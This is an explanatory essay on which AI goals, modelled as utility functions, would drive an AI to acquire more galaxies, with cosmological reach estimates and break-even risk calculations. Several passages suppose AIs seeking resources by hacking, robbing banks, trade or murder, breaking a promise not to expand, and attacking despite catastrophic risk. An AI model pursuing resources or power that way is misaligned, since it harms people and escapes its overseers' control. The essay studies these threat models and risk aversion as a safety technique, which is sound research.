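# Which goals would make an AI want ever more galaxies

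## What an AI could gain from another galaxy, and what it would cost

An artificial intelligence (AI) needs matter, energy and computing hardware to pursue almost any goal. Since 2008, several writers on advanced AI have argued that a capable AI would try to gather these things, a behavior they call resource acquisition, whatever its goal. Nearly all the matter and energy in the universe lies outside the solar system, so the argument extends to other stars and eventually to other galaxies. Some goals would give an AI a reason to settle every galaxy it could reach, while others would require only a single factory.

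### Goals as numbers

Economists describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An option's expected number is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can choose between 100 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 300 or none. If its utility is the number of paperclips, the certain option has a utility of 100 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, so the AI takes the toss. If its utility is 1 whenever at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, the certain option has a utility of 1 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so the AI declines the toss. Whether an AI wants more galaxies depends far more on how its utility rises with the number of things it makes than on what those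 things are.

These numbers get their meaning from choices between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the same idea to moral value in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the long-run future could be. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. An AI's utility function need not look like a person's. *Utility Functions*, a guide for researchers who think about human-level AI, covers functions that economists rarely see, including ones where each further unit adds more utility than the last.

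A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If an AI's final goal is to make paperclips, then obtaining steel, furnaces and electricity is an instrumental goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable AI might have one as odd as this. One of his examples is an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, meaning all the places and times that its influence could reach without travelling faster than light. Such an AI could use the Andromeda galaxy to make more paperclips, which an AI that only wants one full box of them on a desk would not need.

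### Why almost any goal calls for resources, and why that leaves the amount open

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems of very different designs would share certain tendencies, including protecting themselves, guarding their utility functions against modification and acquiring resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power and money would help the robot, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He added that most resources are ultimately in space, so such systems will have a reason to explore space and to be first in each region. Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide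 range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Even if more resources always raise an AI's chance of success, the increase may be large or as small as one part in a trillion. A robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible could use another galaxy to play more of them. A robot that wants to win tomorrow's match would benefit from a faster computer, but not from a galaxy that takes two million years to reach. In the notes to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom allows that an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit, for instance to keep checking its count, but only "if there were no relevant cost".

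Omohundro's rule for dividing resources leads to the same conclusion. He expects a rational system to divide its resources so that the last unit given to each part adds the same amount to expected utility. If the rule also applies to gathering resources, the system should keep gathering until acquiring another unit would lose as much expected utility as the unit adds. The stopping point depends on the utility function and on how much is lost in acquiring each unit, and the general argument specifies neither.

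The general argument is also in some doubt. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He did find a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. This second bias could keep an AI at home as easily as send it out, since trying to reach other galaxies is a gamble.

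### How many galaxies are within reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so no signal from Earth will ever reach some galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the part that a signal could still reach the affectable universe, a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. He estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies (rounded up from 17.5 billion) and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. That is 50 billion to 5 trillion stars per galaxy, so 100 billion is a cautious round figure for the number of stars an AI could gain from one galaxy. These numbers rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant dark energy drives the expansion. Ord warns that the limits may not hold if the expansion is not accelerating.

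No spacecraft travels at the speed of light, and slower craft can reach far fewer galaxies. A craft that keeps up a fixed fraction of light speed covers that same fraction of the radius, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so at 10% of light speed it can reach only a thousandth of the 20 billion galaxies. Keeping up the speed is difficult because expanding space slows anything that coasts. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation might settle other galaxies, assumes probes that get one push at the start and then coast. Its counts are much lower than those from Ord's cube rule.

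| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach of coasting probes (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies in reach at a steady speed (20 billion × speed cubed, after Ord) | One star's output needed to launch all the coasting probes (Armstrong and Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2.5 billion | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 762 million | 10 billion | 6 hours |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 19 billion | 2.3 hours |

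Coasting explains most of the gap at the lower speeds. A probe that sets off at half the speed of light and then coasts gets about half as far as one that holds that speed, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume. The rest of the gap comes from different galaxy counts. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the observable universe has 170 billion bright galaxies, while Ord estimates 400 billion galaxies of all kinds. The disagreement hardly matters for an AI's decision, because on either estimate anything that can travel at half the speed of light could reach at least a hundred million galaxies.

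### What it costs to go

An AI could settle a galaxy with few resources by sending a machine that can copy itself, landing it on an asteroid or planet, and letting it build everything else from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a copying machine of 30 grams, on the model of seeds and acorns. Most of a probe's weight at launch is fuel for braking on arrival, so a probe with fusion rockets that travels at 80% of light speed weighs 15 tonnes. Their plan sends two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where a speck of dust can destroy a probe. To supply the energy, machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. The last column of the table shows how long the swarm would take to power the whole launch.

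Six hours of one star's output, divided among 762 million galaxies, is about 28 millionths of a second per galaxy. If the 30-gram estimate for the copying machine is far too optimistic and it weighs 500 tonnes, the launch takes 11,400 years of that output, or about eight minutes per galaxy. An AI that already held 100 billion stars could power even this heavier launch in under four seconds if it collected energy from every star in the same way (11,400 years is 3.6 × 10^11 seconds).

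Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest assumptions in their design. They write that getting beyond the Local Group, the cluster of 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with our own, would become a problem if there were ten times as many large dust particles as they assume. A mistake about dust could therefore reduce the number of galaxies an AI could reach from billions to a few dozen. Unless there is that much dust, launch energy will almost never be the reason an AI stays in its own galaxy.

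Ord calculates that a civilisation travelling at light speed could get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% of them within 100 billion, while some stars still burn. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, but that is only one part in five billion of the total, so waiting a million years before setting out would lose only about 0.02%. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion. An AI that feared competitors would have less reason to wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first periods of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available.

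An AI might also care less about the far future. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources at a fixed yearly rate. He argues that it would never find a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile, since the same factor shrinks both the value of the resources a later probe uses and the value of what it gains. He adds that this holds up to a constant factor. Between galaxies that constant is enormous, because the AI uses the resources at launch and gains the new galaxy a million or more years later. At a discount rate of 0.01% a year, a million years multiplies the value of a galaxy by e^(-100), about 4 × 10^-44. Even with 100 billion stars, the galaxy would then be worth only about 4 × 10^-33 as much as one star at launch, far too little to justify even a probe that needs so few resources.

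### Three questions about one more galaxy

Arguments about an expanding AI tend to conflate three questions: whether one more galaxy adds anything to the AI's expected utility, whether it adds more than the AI gives up to get it, and whether the AI would risk what it already has for it. An AI that wants 32 paperclips and already has them might gain a trillionth of a percentage point of certainty by using another galaxy to check on them, but lose more than that through the chance that someone objects to the launch.

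The marginal value of a galaxy is how much the agent's expected utility rises when it gains one more. Part of this is direct value, which a galaxy has because the AI can carry out its final goal there. The AI that wants paperclips throughout its light cone can turn the galaxy's iron into paperclips. The rest is instrumental value, which a galaxy has because it makes success somewhere else more likely or cheaper. An AI that cares only about the paperclips in one warehouse on Earth gets no direct value from Andromeda, though it might want the place for spare copies of itself or as a defence against attackers. So:

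net gain from a galaxy = direct value + instrumental value − costs

Because an AI could so easily supply the energy for launch, the drawbacks that matter come from other agents, who may already hold the galaxy or object to the AI's having it. Omohundro expects AIs to use means ranging from trade to murder to get resources that others hold, and each of these would require the AI to give up or risk something if the owner can fight back.

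The AI's own colonies may also turn against it. Ord suggests that a spacefaring civilisation's values could drift until its original aims fail, and that its outposts could spread wars and ideologies to one another for as long as they remain in contact. An AI has some protection that people lack. Bostrom points out that software can make exact duplicates of itself, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme a colony may be only two copying steps from home, which leaves little room for gradual change. But even an exact copy could change over the billions of years it then spends on its own, and Omohundro expects AIs to redesign themselves. He also thinks an AI would be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment. On Ord's figures, the expansion of the universe will have cut the groups of galaxies off from each other after about 150 billion years, and a hostile colony in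 one group could then no longer attack another group.

### A standard test case

The question about risk needs a concrete choice, the same one for every goal. Let an AI hold one galaxy securely. It may try for all 20 billion. If the attempt fails, which happens with probability p, its enemies throw it back to a single star system. Call this the standard test case. With U for the AI's utility function, the AI does better to try when

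(1 − p) × U(20 billion galaxies) + p × U(one star system) > U(one galaxy)

The break-even risk is the chance of failure at which the AI is indifferent between trying and staying put. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives

break-even risk = [U(20 billion galaxies) − U(one galaxy)] / [U(20 billion galaxies) − U(one star system)]

The numerator is what the AI gains if it succeeds, and the denominator is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the ratio, so we can set the utility of the star system to 0 and that of all 20 billion galaxies to 1. If one galaxy then has a utility of 0.9, the break-even risk is 0.1. Such an AI would gain from more galaxies and has more than enough resources for the probes, but it would still turn down an attempt with a one-in-five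 chance of failure, because the attempt has an expected utility of 0.8 and the AI already has 0.9.

Success multiplies the AI's resources by 20 billion and failure divides them by 100 billion, so the two changes are roughly similar in proportion. The AI's goal determines how much utility it gains or loses in each case.

Failure is worse in the test case than in most ways of expanding. If a probe hits a dust grain, its sender loses only the probe. The test case models failures in which the AI loses its home galaxy, which would happen only if the attempt started a war that the AI then lost, or created a colony that came back to conquer it. The test case also assumes that the AI gets the 20 billion galaxies at once, whereas a real AI would wait tens of billions of years for most of them.

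## Goals whose value rises in proportion to resources

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally has a linear goal, meaning one whose utility rises in proportion to the resources used for it. A paperclip takes about a gram of iron. Ord gives the average star half the mass of the Sun, so if iron makes up about a thousandth of that mass, as it does in the Sun, a galaxy of 100 billion stars holds enough for 10^41 paperclips. A second galaxy adds another 10^41, and so does the last of the 20 billion.

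A goal is linear when its items count separately and each new one takes as much matter as the one before. A goal of proving interesting theorems would probably fail the second condition, because the easy theorems would run out. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay on how agents value resources, treats this as the usual case, because agents do the best available things first and those tend to run out. The paperclip AI avoids the problem because it can repeat its best thing, and each copy counts as much as the original. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on a linear view, one arrangement of matter is the most efficient and the ideal future repeats it as often as possible.

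Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is an example of a linear view, on which value rises in proportion to resources. On such a view, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future within reach. The proportion is approximate, since a small settlement may gain or lose from growing, but it should hold at scales large enough that the universe looks much the same everywhere, which Ord puts at about 300 million light years. Each star is therefore worth about the same, and a large galaxy is worth more than a small one.

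The direct value of another galaxy is far greater than that of the energy needed to launch a probe to it, which is about eight minutes of one star's output even for the heavy copying machine. If the AI wants computation and the new galaxy's stars shine for ten billion years, it uses about 500 seconds of one star's output to gain about 3 × 10^28 seconds' worth. It would send the probe even if the chance of arrival were one in 10^25.

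### Staking a galaxy on one chance in 20 billion

For a linear AI we can measure utility in galaxies, so the three outcomes of the standard test case (success, staying put and failure) have utilities of 20 billion, 1 and 10^-11. Then

break-even risk = (20 billion − 1) / (20 billion − 10^-11) ≈ 1 − 5 × 10^-11

The AI would try whenever its chance of success was better than one in 20 billion. Failure would leave it a star system, but that hardly matters, because even a galaxy is a negligible fraction of what it could win.

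The linear AI is less willing to gamble when it has more to lose. If it held half of the reachable galaxies, its break-even risk would be about 50%, and if it held 99% of them, about 1%. Its prospects count the same way as its holdings, so an AI with a 90% chance of getting everything by waiting would turn down an attempt today with an 85% chance of success. The extreme figure in the test case depends on the assumption that an AI that stays put will never have more than its one galaxy.

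An AI whose goal is linear in resources would be hard to buy off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A linear AI would take the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average. If it had one chance in a thousand of winning everything, it would not give up that chance for less than 20 million galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar choice to show why linear views can seem fanatical. The choice is between a happy, free and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly better, since a 0.001% chance of 20 billion galaxies is worth 200,000 galaxies on average. They add that someone could hold a linear view of value and still accept a rule against taking such gambles. An AI could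 have such a rule too, but then its choices would no longer follow from a linear utility function alone.

### Why a linear AI can afford to wait

Ord finds that the radius of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or about 1.8 × 10^-10. That works out to about three galaxies a year.

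A linear AI would not necessarily leave at once, even though Ord notes that delay loses thousands of stars every second, because it compares that loss with everything else it stands to gain. Ord's table of delays gives a loss of about 2% for 100 million years and about 20% for a billion. An AI could therefore spend 50 million years on a change that raised its chance of success from 98% to 99%.

Better engineering could be worth as much as a lower risk. If research raised the speed of an AI's spacecraft from 80% to 81% of light speed, the AI could reach 3.8% more galaxies under Ord's cube rule. It would have to wait about 200 million years to lose that many at the yearly rate above. For an AI that wants paperclips, learning to make twice as many from each kilogram of iron would be worth as much as doubling the affectable universe.

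The stars also burn fuel while the AI prepares. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes roughly one part in ten billion of its fuel. Most stars are smaller and waste a smaller share, so the burned fuel increases the yearly loss by at most about half.

Some galaxies are already permanently out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the edge of the affectable universe, which astronomers call the event horizon, at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light reaching us from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, lie beyond it.

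A linear AI might have good reason to hurry if someone could shut it down or get ahead of it. Suppose an attempt now has a 50% chance of success, and five years of preparation would raise that to 60%. If the AI runs a 1% risk each year of losing its chance altogether, its chance of success after waiting is 0.99^5 × 60%, or about 57%, so it should wait. At a yearly risk of 5%, that figure falls to about 46%, so it should act now. The two options are equal at a yearly risk of about 3.6%. The expansion of the universe over those five years reduces the AI's prospects by only about one billionth, which is too little to affect the decision.

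### Goals that rise faster than resources

Some goals would make each new galaxy worth more than the one before. Economists call such a utility function convex, because its graph bends upwards. If an AI's utility is the square of the number of galaxies it holds, the first galaxy adds 1, the second adds 3 and the 20 billionth adds about 40 billion. In the standard test case its break-even risk is 1 − 2.5 × 10^-21, so it would stake its one galaxy on a chance as small as one in 4 × 10^20 of getting all 20 billion.

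An AI that wanted as much computation as possible, and used black holes to absorb the waste, could get more from a second galaxy than from the first if it could bring the matter of both together. A computer that erases information has to get rid of entropy, a measure of disorder, and a black hole can absorb an enormous amount of it. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes. Doubling the mass doubles the horizon's width and so quadruples its area. Two equal black holes that merge can therefore hold up to twice as much entropy as they held apart.

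The expansion of the universe prevents the AI from merging all the matter it could reach. Ord calculates that even something moving at light speed can go only halfway to the edge of the affectable universe and still return. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Bringing whole galaxies back at near light speed would also use up much of their mass as fuel. More realistically, the AI would merge matter within each group of galaxies that gravity already holds together. Its utility would then rise with the square of the mass inside a group, but only in proportion to the number of groups. On the scale of billions of galaxies, it would behave much like the paperclip AI.

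Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside convex moral views, on which value rises faster than resources. They argue that only linear views are separable at large scales, meaning that each parcel of matter adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere. On a convex view, the value of a happy planet would depend on how many galaxies other people had settled. In a note, they call convex views "ultra-fanatical" because someone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

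Some convex goals make an AI much more impatient than others. An AI whose utility is the square of its number of galaxies loses about 4 × 10^-10 of that utility by waiting a year. This is twice the linear AI's loss, but still so small that the AI can prepare almost as patiently. But if an AI's utility doubles with every additional galaxy, losing three galaxies to a year's delay cuts the utility of its best outcome to an eighth. It would rather leave now with a 7/8 chance of losing everything than leave safely next year.

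*All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests how an AI might acquire an exponential goal. If the AI wants the number stored in its reward memory to be as large as possible, each extra bit of memory roughly doubles the largest number it can store. In the essay's story, such an AI has taken over nearly everything except one townhouse, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI attacks anyway, with one chance in 80 billion of success. In the comments, someone recalls that the universe's expansion puts six stars a day out of reach, and expects a convex AI to take great risks to leave a second sooner. The true figure is far higher, thousands of stars a second according to Ord, but only an AI with something like an exponential goal would have much reason to hurry because of it.

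Other commenters doubt that a convex AI would survive long enough to matter. An AI whose utility is the square of its resources will accept a fair double-or-nothing bet, because the bet doubles its expected utility. It will keep accepting such bets, and after 40 of them it has about one chance in a trillion of having anything left. But another commenter points out that an AI that had already secured everything its rivals could have owned would have no one left to bet with, so the danger of losing everything would come mostly while it still had rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill's objections are about whether convex views are plausible as morality, which an AI's goal need not be.

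### Whether value can keep rising for ever

A linear AI also runs into trouble if it thinks its possible gains might be unlimited. One example is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, an early puzzle in probability theory. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The AI gets 2 galaxies if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possibility contributes one galaxy to the average (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8), and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the average is infinite. The AI would therefore give up any finite number of galaxies to play.

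Suppose an AI values galaxies in proportion to their number and enters a lottery whose expected prize is infinite, though every actual prize is finite. If it won 8 galaxies, it would trade them for a new ticket, and it would do the same with 8 trillion. It therefore prefers the ticket to any prize it could win, which seems to be a flaw in its preferences. Someone could charge it a fee for each new draw indefinitely.

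In the universe that Ord describes, the problem goes away because no prize can exceed 20 billion galaxies. The first 34 outcomes contribute one galaxy each and all the rest together contribute about 1.2, so a ticket is worth about 35 galaxies. But this limit doesn't protect an AI that gives even a tiny probability to much larger universes. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* argues that those probabilities can't shrink fast enough, as universes get larger, for the expected utility of a convex or even a linear agent to be finite.

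Suppose the AI halves its probability for a hypothesis with every extra bit needed to write it down, a common way of favouring simple explanations. At 8 bits per character, changing "10^100 galaxies" to "10^1000 galaxies" adds one character, which divides the probability by 256 and multiplies the prize by 10^900. Each further zero divides the probability by 256 again but multiplies the prize by even more, so the sum of prize times probability does not converge. If every option has some chance of leading to such prizes, every option's expected utility is infinite or undefined, so the AI can't use it to choose between them.

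A simpler example avoids infinite sums. The AI can have one galaxy for certain or a 99.9% chance of ten. It takes the gamble, which is worth 9.99 galaxies on average. It should also accept every later offer that cuts its chance of winning by another thousandth and multiplies the prize by ten. After 23,000 rounds, it has given up its certain galaxy for about one chance in ten billion of winning 10^23,000 galaxies. An agent can avoid this outcome only by refusing at least one swap, however good it looks, or by preferring each step to the one before while still preferring the start to the finish. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this kind of fanaticism among the reasons to treat value as bounded, citing Paul Christiano's *Better impossibility result for unbounded utilities* (2022) and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024).

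The commenter who raised the convergence problem suggests fixing it for linear agents by giving less weight to resources that are less likely under a universal probability distribution. This limits the total because the probabilities add up to at most 1. An AI with this fix could still value every reachable galaxy about equally if those galaxies had similar weights.

### Betting everything on unlikely physics

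An AI with a very large but finite goal avoids the problem of infinite sums, but it may still care mostly about remote possibilities. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Anna Salamon based mostly on Carl Shulman's work, considers AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth is already enough. If the maximum is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance, which yields 100 billion times as many copies on average. Salamon gave the talk at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and MIRI, the institute where both had worked, published the transcript in 2014.

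Her third case is an AI whose maximum is far higher than the universe can hold, such as 10^200 copies. Suppose it gives a probability of 10^-20 to strange physics, perhaps wormholes, that would open up enough resources for all of them. The reachable universe has at most 10^23 stars, on Ord's estimate. Even if each star could supply 10^60 copies, ordinary expansion would yield at most 10^83 copies, while the chance of strange physics would yield an expected 10^180. The AI would therefore use its galaxies mainly to find and exploit the new physics.

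Salamon concludes that the prospect of a physics breakthrough "may well leave [an AI] fairly risk-averse" about ordinary resources, because the ability to do physics experiments doesn't rise in proportion to how much of the universe the AI holds. If one galaxy gave the AI 99% of the chance of a breakthrough that all 20 billion would give it, and a single star system gave it 50%, its break-even risk in the standard test case would be (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.5), or 2%. An AI that would otherwise have staked its galaxy on a one-in-20-billion chance of success would now refuse an attempt with a 3% chance of failure.

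The 99% and 50% figures are made up, and the result depends on them. If the breakthrough needed a vast number of independent attempts, each with a tiny chance of success, doubling the resources would almost double the chance, and the AI would want more galaxies as much as before. If it needed one very clever experiment, a single galaxy might be far more than enough. A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests, much like Salamon, that the best plan for convex and even linear agents may be to secure enough research capacity, perhaps a few galaxies' worth, and then avoid further gambles. It adds that competition for whatever the new physics opened up would complicate matters.

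The AI's caution would apply to wars and risky conquests but might not extend to the experiments. Salamon describes the AI as gambling everything it has on the strange physics. If the only promising experiment had a 99% chance of destroying the AI's home galaxy, and nearly all of its expected utility came from the other 1%, it would run the experiment unless it could find a safer way to learn the same thing.

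In the abstract for his talk *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Carl Shulman argues that AIs with very different utility functions will be risk-averse about resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Going by Salamon's examples, the exceptions would include AIs whose utility reaches its maximum at close to the amount of resources the reachable universe can supply. A truly linear goal has no maximum, so an AI with such a goal would be among those that gamble on strange physics, unless it thought such physics was impossible or too unlikely for the possible gain to justify the gamble.

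To an AI that values resources linearly, an unlikely alternative to standard cosmology could matter more than the standard picture. Ord notes some evidence against accelerating expansion, which his limits on reachable galaxies assume. If the AI gave a 1% chance to a universe in which a million times as many galaxies would eventually come within reach, that possibility would hold about 10,000 times as much expected value as the standard picture, so the AI would plan mostly for it. It would also have less reason to hurry, because distant galaxies might never slip out of reach if expansion weren't accelerating.

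## Goals with diminishing returns: logarithmic and bounded utility

For a linear AI, the 20 billionth galaxy adds as much utility as the first. Many other goals have diminishing returns, with each further galaxy adding less than the one before. An AI with such a goal is risk-averse in resources, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Its caution depends on how quickly the value of extra galaxies falls. In the standard test case, one such AI would accept a 45% chance of losing its galaxy, while another would refuse a one-in-a-billion chance.

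### How value can flatten

Suppose an AI plays a game in which every position allows two moves. To look ten moves ahead it has to examine 1,024 positions, and to look eleven ahead, 2,048, so each extra move takes twice as much computation. If the AI values each extra move of lookahead equally, its goal is logarithmic, meaning its utility rises by the same amount each time its resources double. Expanding from one galaxy to 20 billion would double its computing power about 34 times, so it could look about 34 moves further ahead. In a game with 32 moves per position, each extra move would take five doublings, so the AI could look only about seven moves further.

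Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, cites studies that find diminishing returns in other areas. For example, people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, and research becomes less productive as more effort goes into it.

An AI with logarithmic utility values R galaxies at ln R, so each additional galaxy adds about 1/R units of utility. An AI with a million galaxies gains about a millionth of a unit from the next one. Its utility still has no upper limit, because every doubling of R adds about 0.69 units.

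Bounded goals have a maximum value. Suppose an AI wants to win a raffle in which the other players hold K tickets, and it can turn each unit of resources into one ticket. With R tickets, its chance of winning is R/(R + K). This is one half when R equals K, and it approaches 1 as R grows but never reaches it. The marginal value of resources is K/(R + K)^2.

Another bounded goal is to succeed at least once in repeated attempts at a task. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n. Vallstrom gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, and suggests that it may apply to colonizing space. He calls these returns logarithmic, but they flatten much faster, since a logarithm grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. The same curve can be written as 1 − e^(−aR), where a larger a makes it flatten faster. Its marginal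 value is a × e^(−aR). Economists call this form constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because an agent with this utility function has the same attitude to a given gamble however much it already holds.

These marginal values never reach zero, however large R gets. The raffle AI never holds every ticket, and the AI that makes repeated attempts can always make failure slightly less likely, so neither AI's bounded goal is ever completely satisfied.

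### Why all of these AIs would take a free galaxy

Suppose an AI knows exactly what each of its options will bring, and the options differ only in how many galaxies it ends up with. If its utility always rises with the number of galaxies, it picks the option that gives it the most, whatever the shape of the utility curve. Linear, logarithmic, raffle and CARA AIs therefore all rank the options in the same order.

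If a launch uses eight minutes of one star's output and is certain to gain the Andromeda galaxy, all four AIs will launch, provided they don't discount the distant future. For a CARA AI with a = 1 per star system, the utility added by the second galaxy has about 43 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The AI still launches because it has nothing to weigh against that gain.

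In practice, a CARA AI might overlook a gain this small. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so an AI that stored its utility this way would round it to exactly 1 at about 40 star systems and treat having any more systems than that as equally good.

The shape of the curve matters once the AI faces a risk or cares about something besides resources. Suppose each AI holds one galaxy, has promised never to leave it, and cares about the promise a millionth as much as it cares about the difference between holding one star system and holding all 20 billion galaxies. The other galaxies make up almost all of that difference for the linear AI and about half of it for the logarithmic AI, so both break the promise. For the raffle AI, with K equal to one star system, they make up only two parts in 100 billion of the difference, so it keeps the promise, as does the CARA AI.

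### What they would risk for more

The next table shows the results for each utility function in the standard test case, with K set to one star system (10^-11 galaxies) and a set to 1 per star system. Gain and loss are relative to staying put, and the break-even risk is the gain divided by gain plus loss.

| Goal | Utility of R galaxies | Marginal value | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Break-even risk |
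|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 20 billion | 1 | almost 1 |
| Logarithmic | ln R | 1/R | 23.7 | 25.3 | 0.48 |
| Raffle | R/(R + K) | K/(R + K)^2 | 10^-11 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| CARA | 1 − e^(−aR) | a × e^(−aR) | about 10^(−43 billion) | 0.37 | too small to matter |

The logarithmic AI values proportional changes in its resources. Success would double its resources about 34 times and failure would halve them about 37 times, so it will try if its chance of failure is below about 48%. An AI that will stake a whole galaxy on such odds is not very cautious, even though each new galaxy is worth less to it than the last.

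The result for the logarithmic AI depends heavily on how bad failure is, because ln R falls without limit as R approaches zero. If failure left the AI one gram of matter, about 10^-44 galaxies, the loss would be 101 units and the break-even risk would fall to 19%. If failure left it nothing, it would refuse any risk. The raffle AI's utility can't fall below zero, so losing everything would only double its loss, from 0.5 to 1.

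The two bounded goals differ so much because they approach their ceilings at different rates. Each doubling of resources roughly halves the fraction of maximum utility that the raffle AI still lacks, but squares that fraction for the CARA AI. If both start one part in 100 short, three doublings leave the raffle AI about one part in 800 short and the CARA AI one part in 10^16 short. At one galaxy, which is 37 doublings above a star system, the raffle AI still has one part in 100 billion left to gain, and the CARA AI has essentially nothing.

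Some bounded goals flatten far more slowly than either. With the utility function 1 − 1/(1 + ln(1 + R/K)) and K set to one star system, an AI with one galaxy is still 3.8% short of its maximum utility. It would be 2.0% short with all 20 billion galaxies and 59% short after a failed gamble. Its break-even risk is therefore (3.8 − 2.0) / (59 − 2.0), or about 3%, so a bound on utility alone doesn't make an AI unwilling to gamble.

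The scale of the goal can matter more than its shape. If K is one galaxy, the raffle AI has a break-even risk of one half, slightly higher than the logarithmic AI's. A CARA AI with a at 1 per galaxy would accept a 37% chance of failure. If K is 20 trillion galaxies, a thousand times as many as the AI could reach, the raffle AI's utility rises almost linearly within that reach, and it gambles almost exactly as a linear AI would. All these figures assume that the AI counts only what it produces itself and ignores similar things elsewhere in the universe.

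### Whether diminishing returns could explain an empty galaxy

Vallstrom uses diminishing returns to address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if planets suited to complex life are common. He calculates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the Milky Way from a point near its centre in about 500,000 years, so a single ambitious civilization would have been enough to fill the galaxy. He suggests that old societies and very advanced AIs gain so little from further material resources that they have no incentive to take a whole galaxy.

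Under Vallstrom's strict definition, a quantity has diminishing returns only if it eventually grows more slowly than every root function, such as the square root or the cube root. Logarithms meet this definition, but square roots don't. In the standard test case, an AI whose utility was the square root of its number of galaxies would risk its one galaxy for a 1 in 141,000 chance of success, so Vallstrom is right to exclude such goals.

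A logarithmic goal still gives a civilization a strong reason to expand. Vallstrom reports that world income per head has grown about 15-fold since the industrial revolution began, or just under four doublings. Moving from one star system to a galaxy of 100 billion stars is about 37 doublings of resources. If the population stayed the same and its wellbeing rose with the logarithm of its resources, settling the galaxy would be worth more than nine times as much as that income growth.

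Diminishing returns alone don't remove the incentive to acquire more galaxies. An AI whose utility keeps rising will take another galaxy if doing so carries no risk and uses up nothing it values. Vallstrom's explanation therefore works only if expansion is risky, uses up something the AI values, or serves a goal that a finite amount of resources can fully achieve.

He does argue that old societies, if they are cooperative, would need a good reason to build something with as much impact as a civilization that uses the energy of an entire galaxy. For a civilization with a logarithmic goal, this reluctance would have to outweigh the value of all 37 doublings. A much weaker reluctance would be enough for a raffle goal with a K far smaller than the energy of a star system. Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If K were that amount of energy, a civilization that already used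 its whole star would be less than one part in a billion short of its ceiling, and even a slight reluctance to disturb the galaxy would stop it from expanding.

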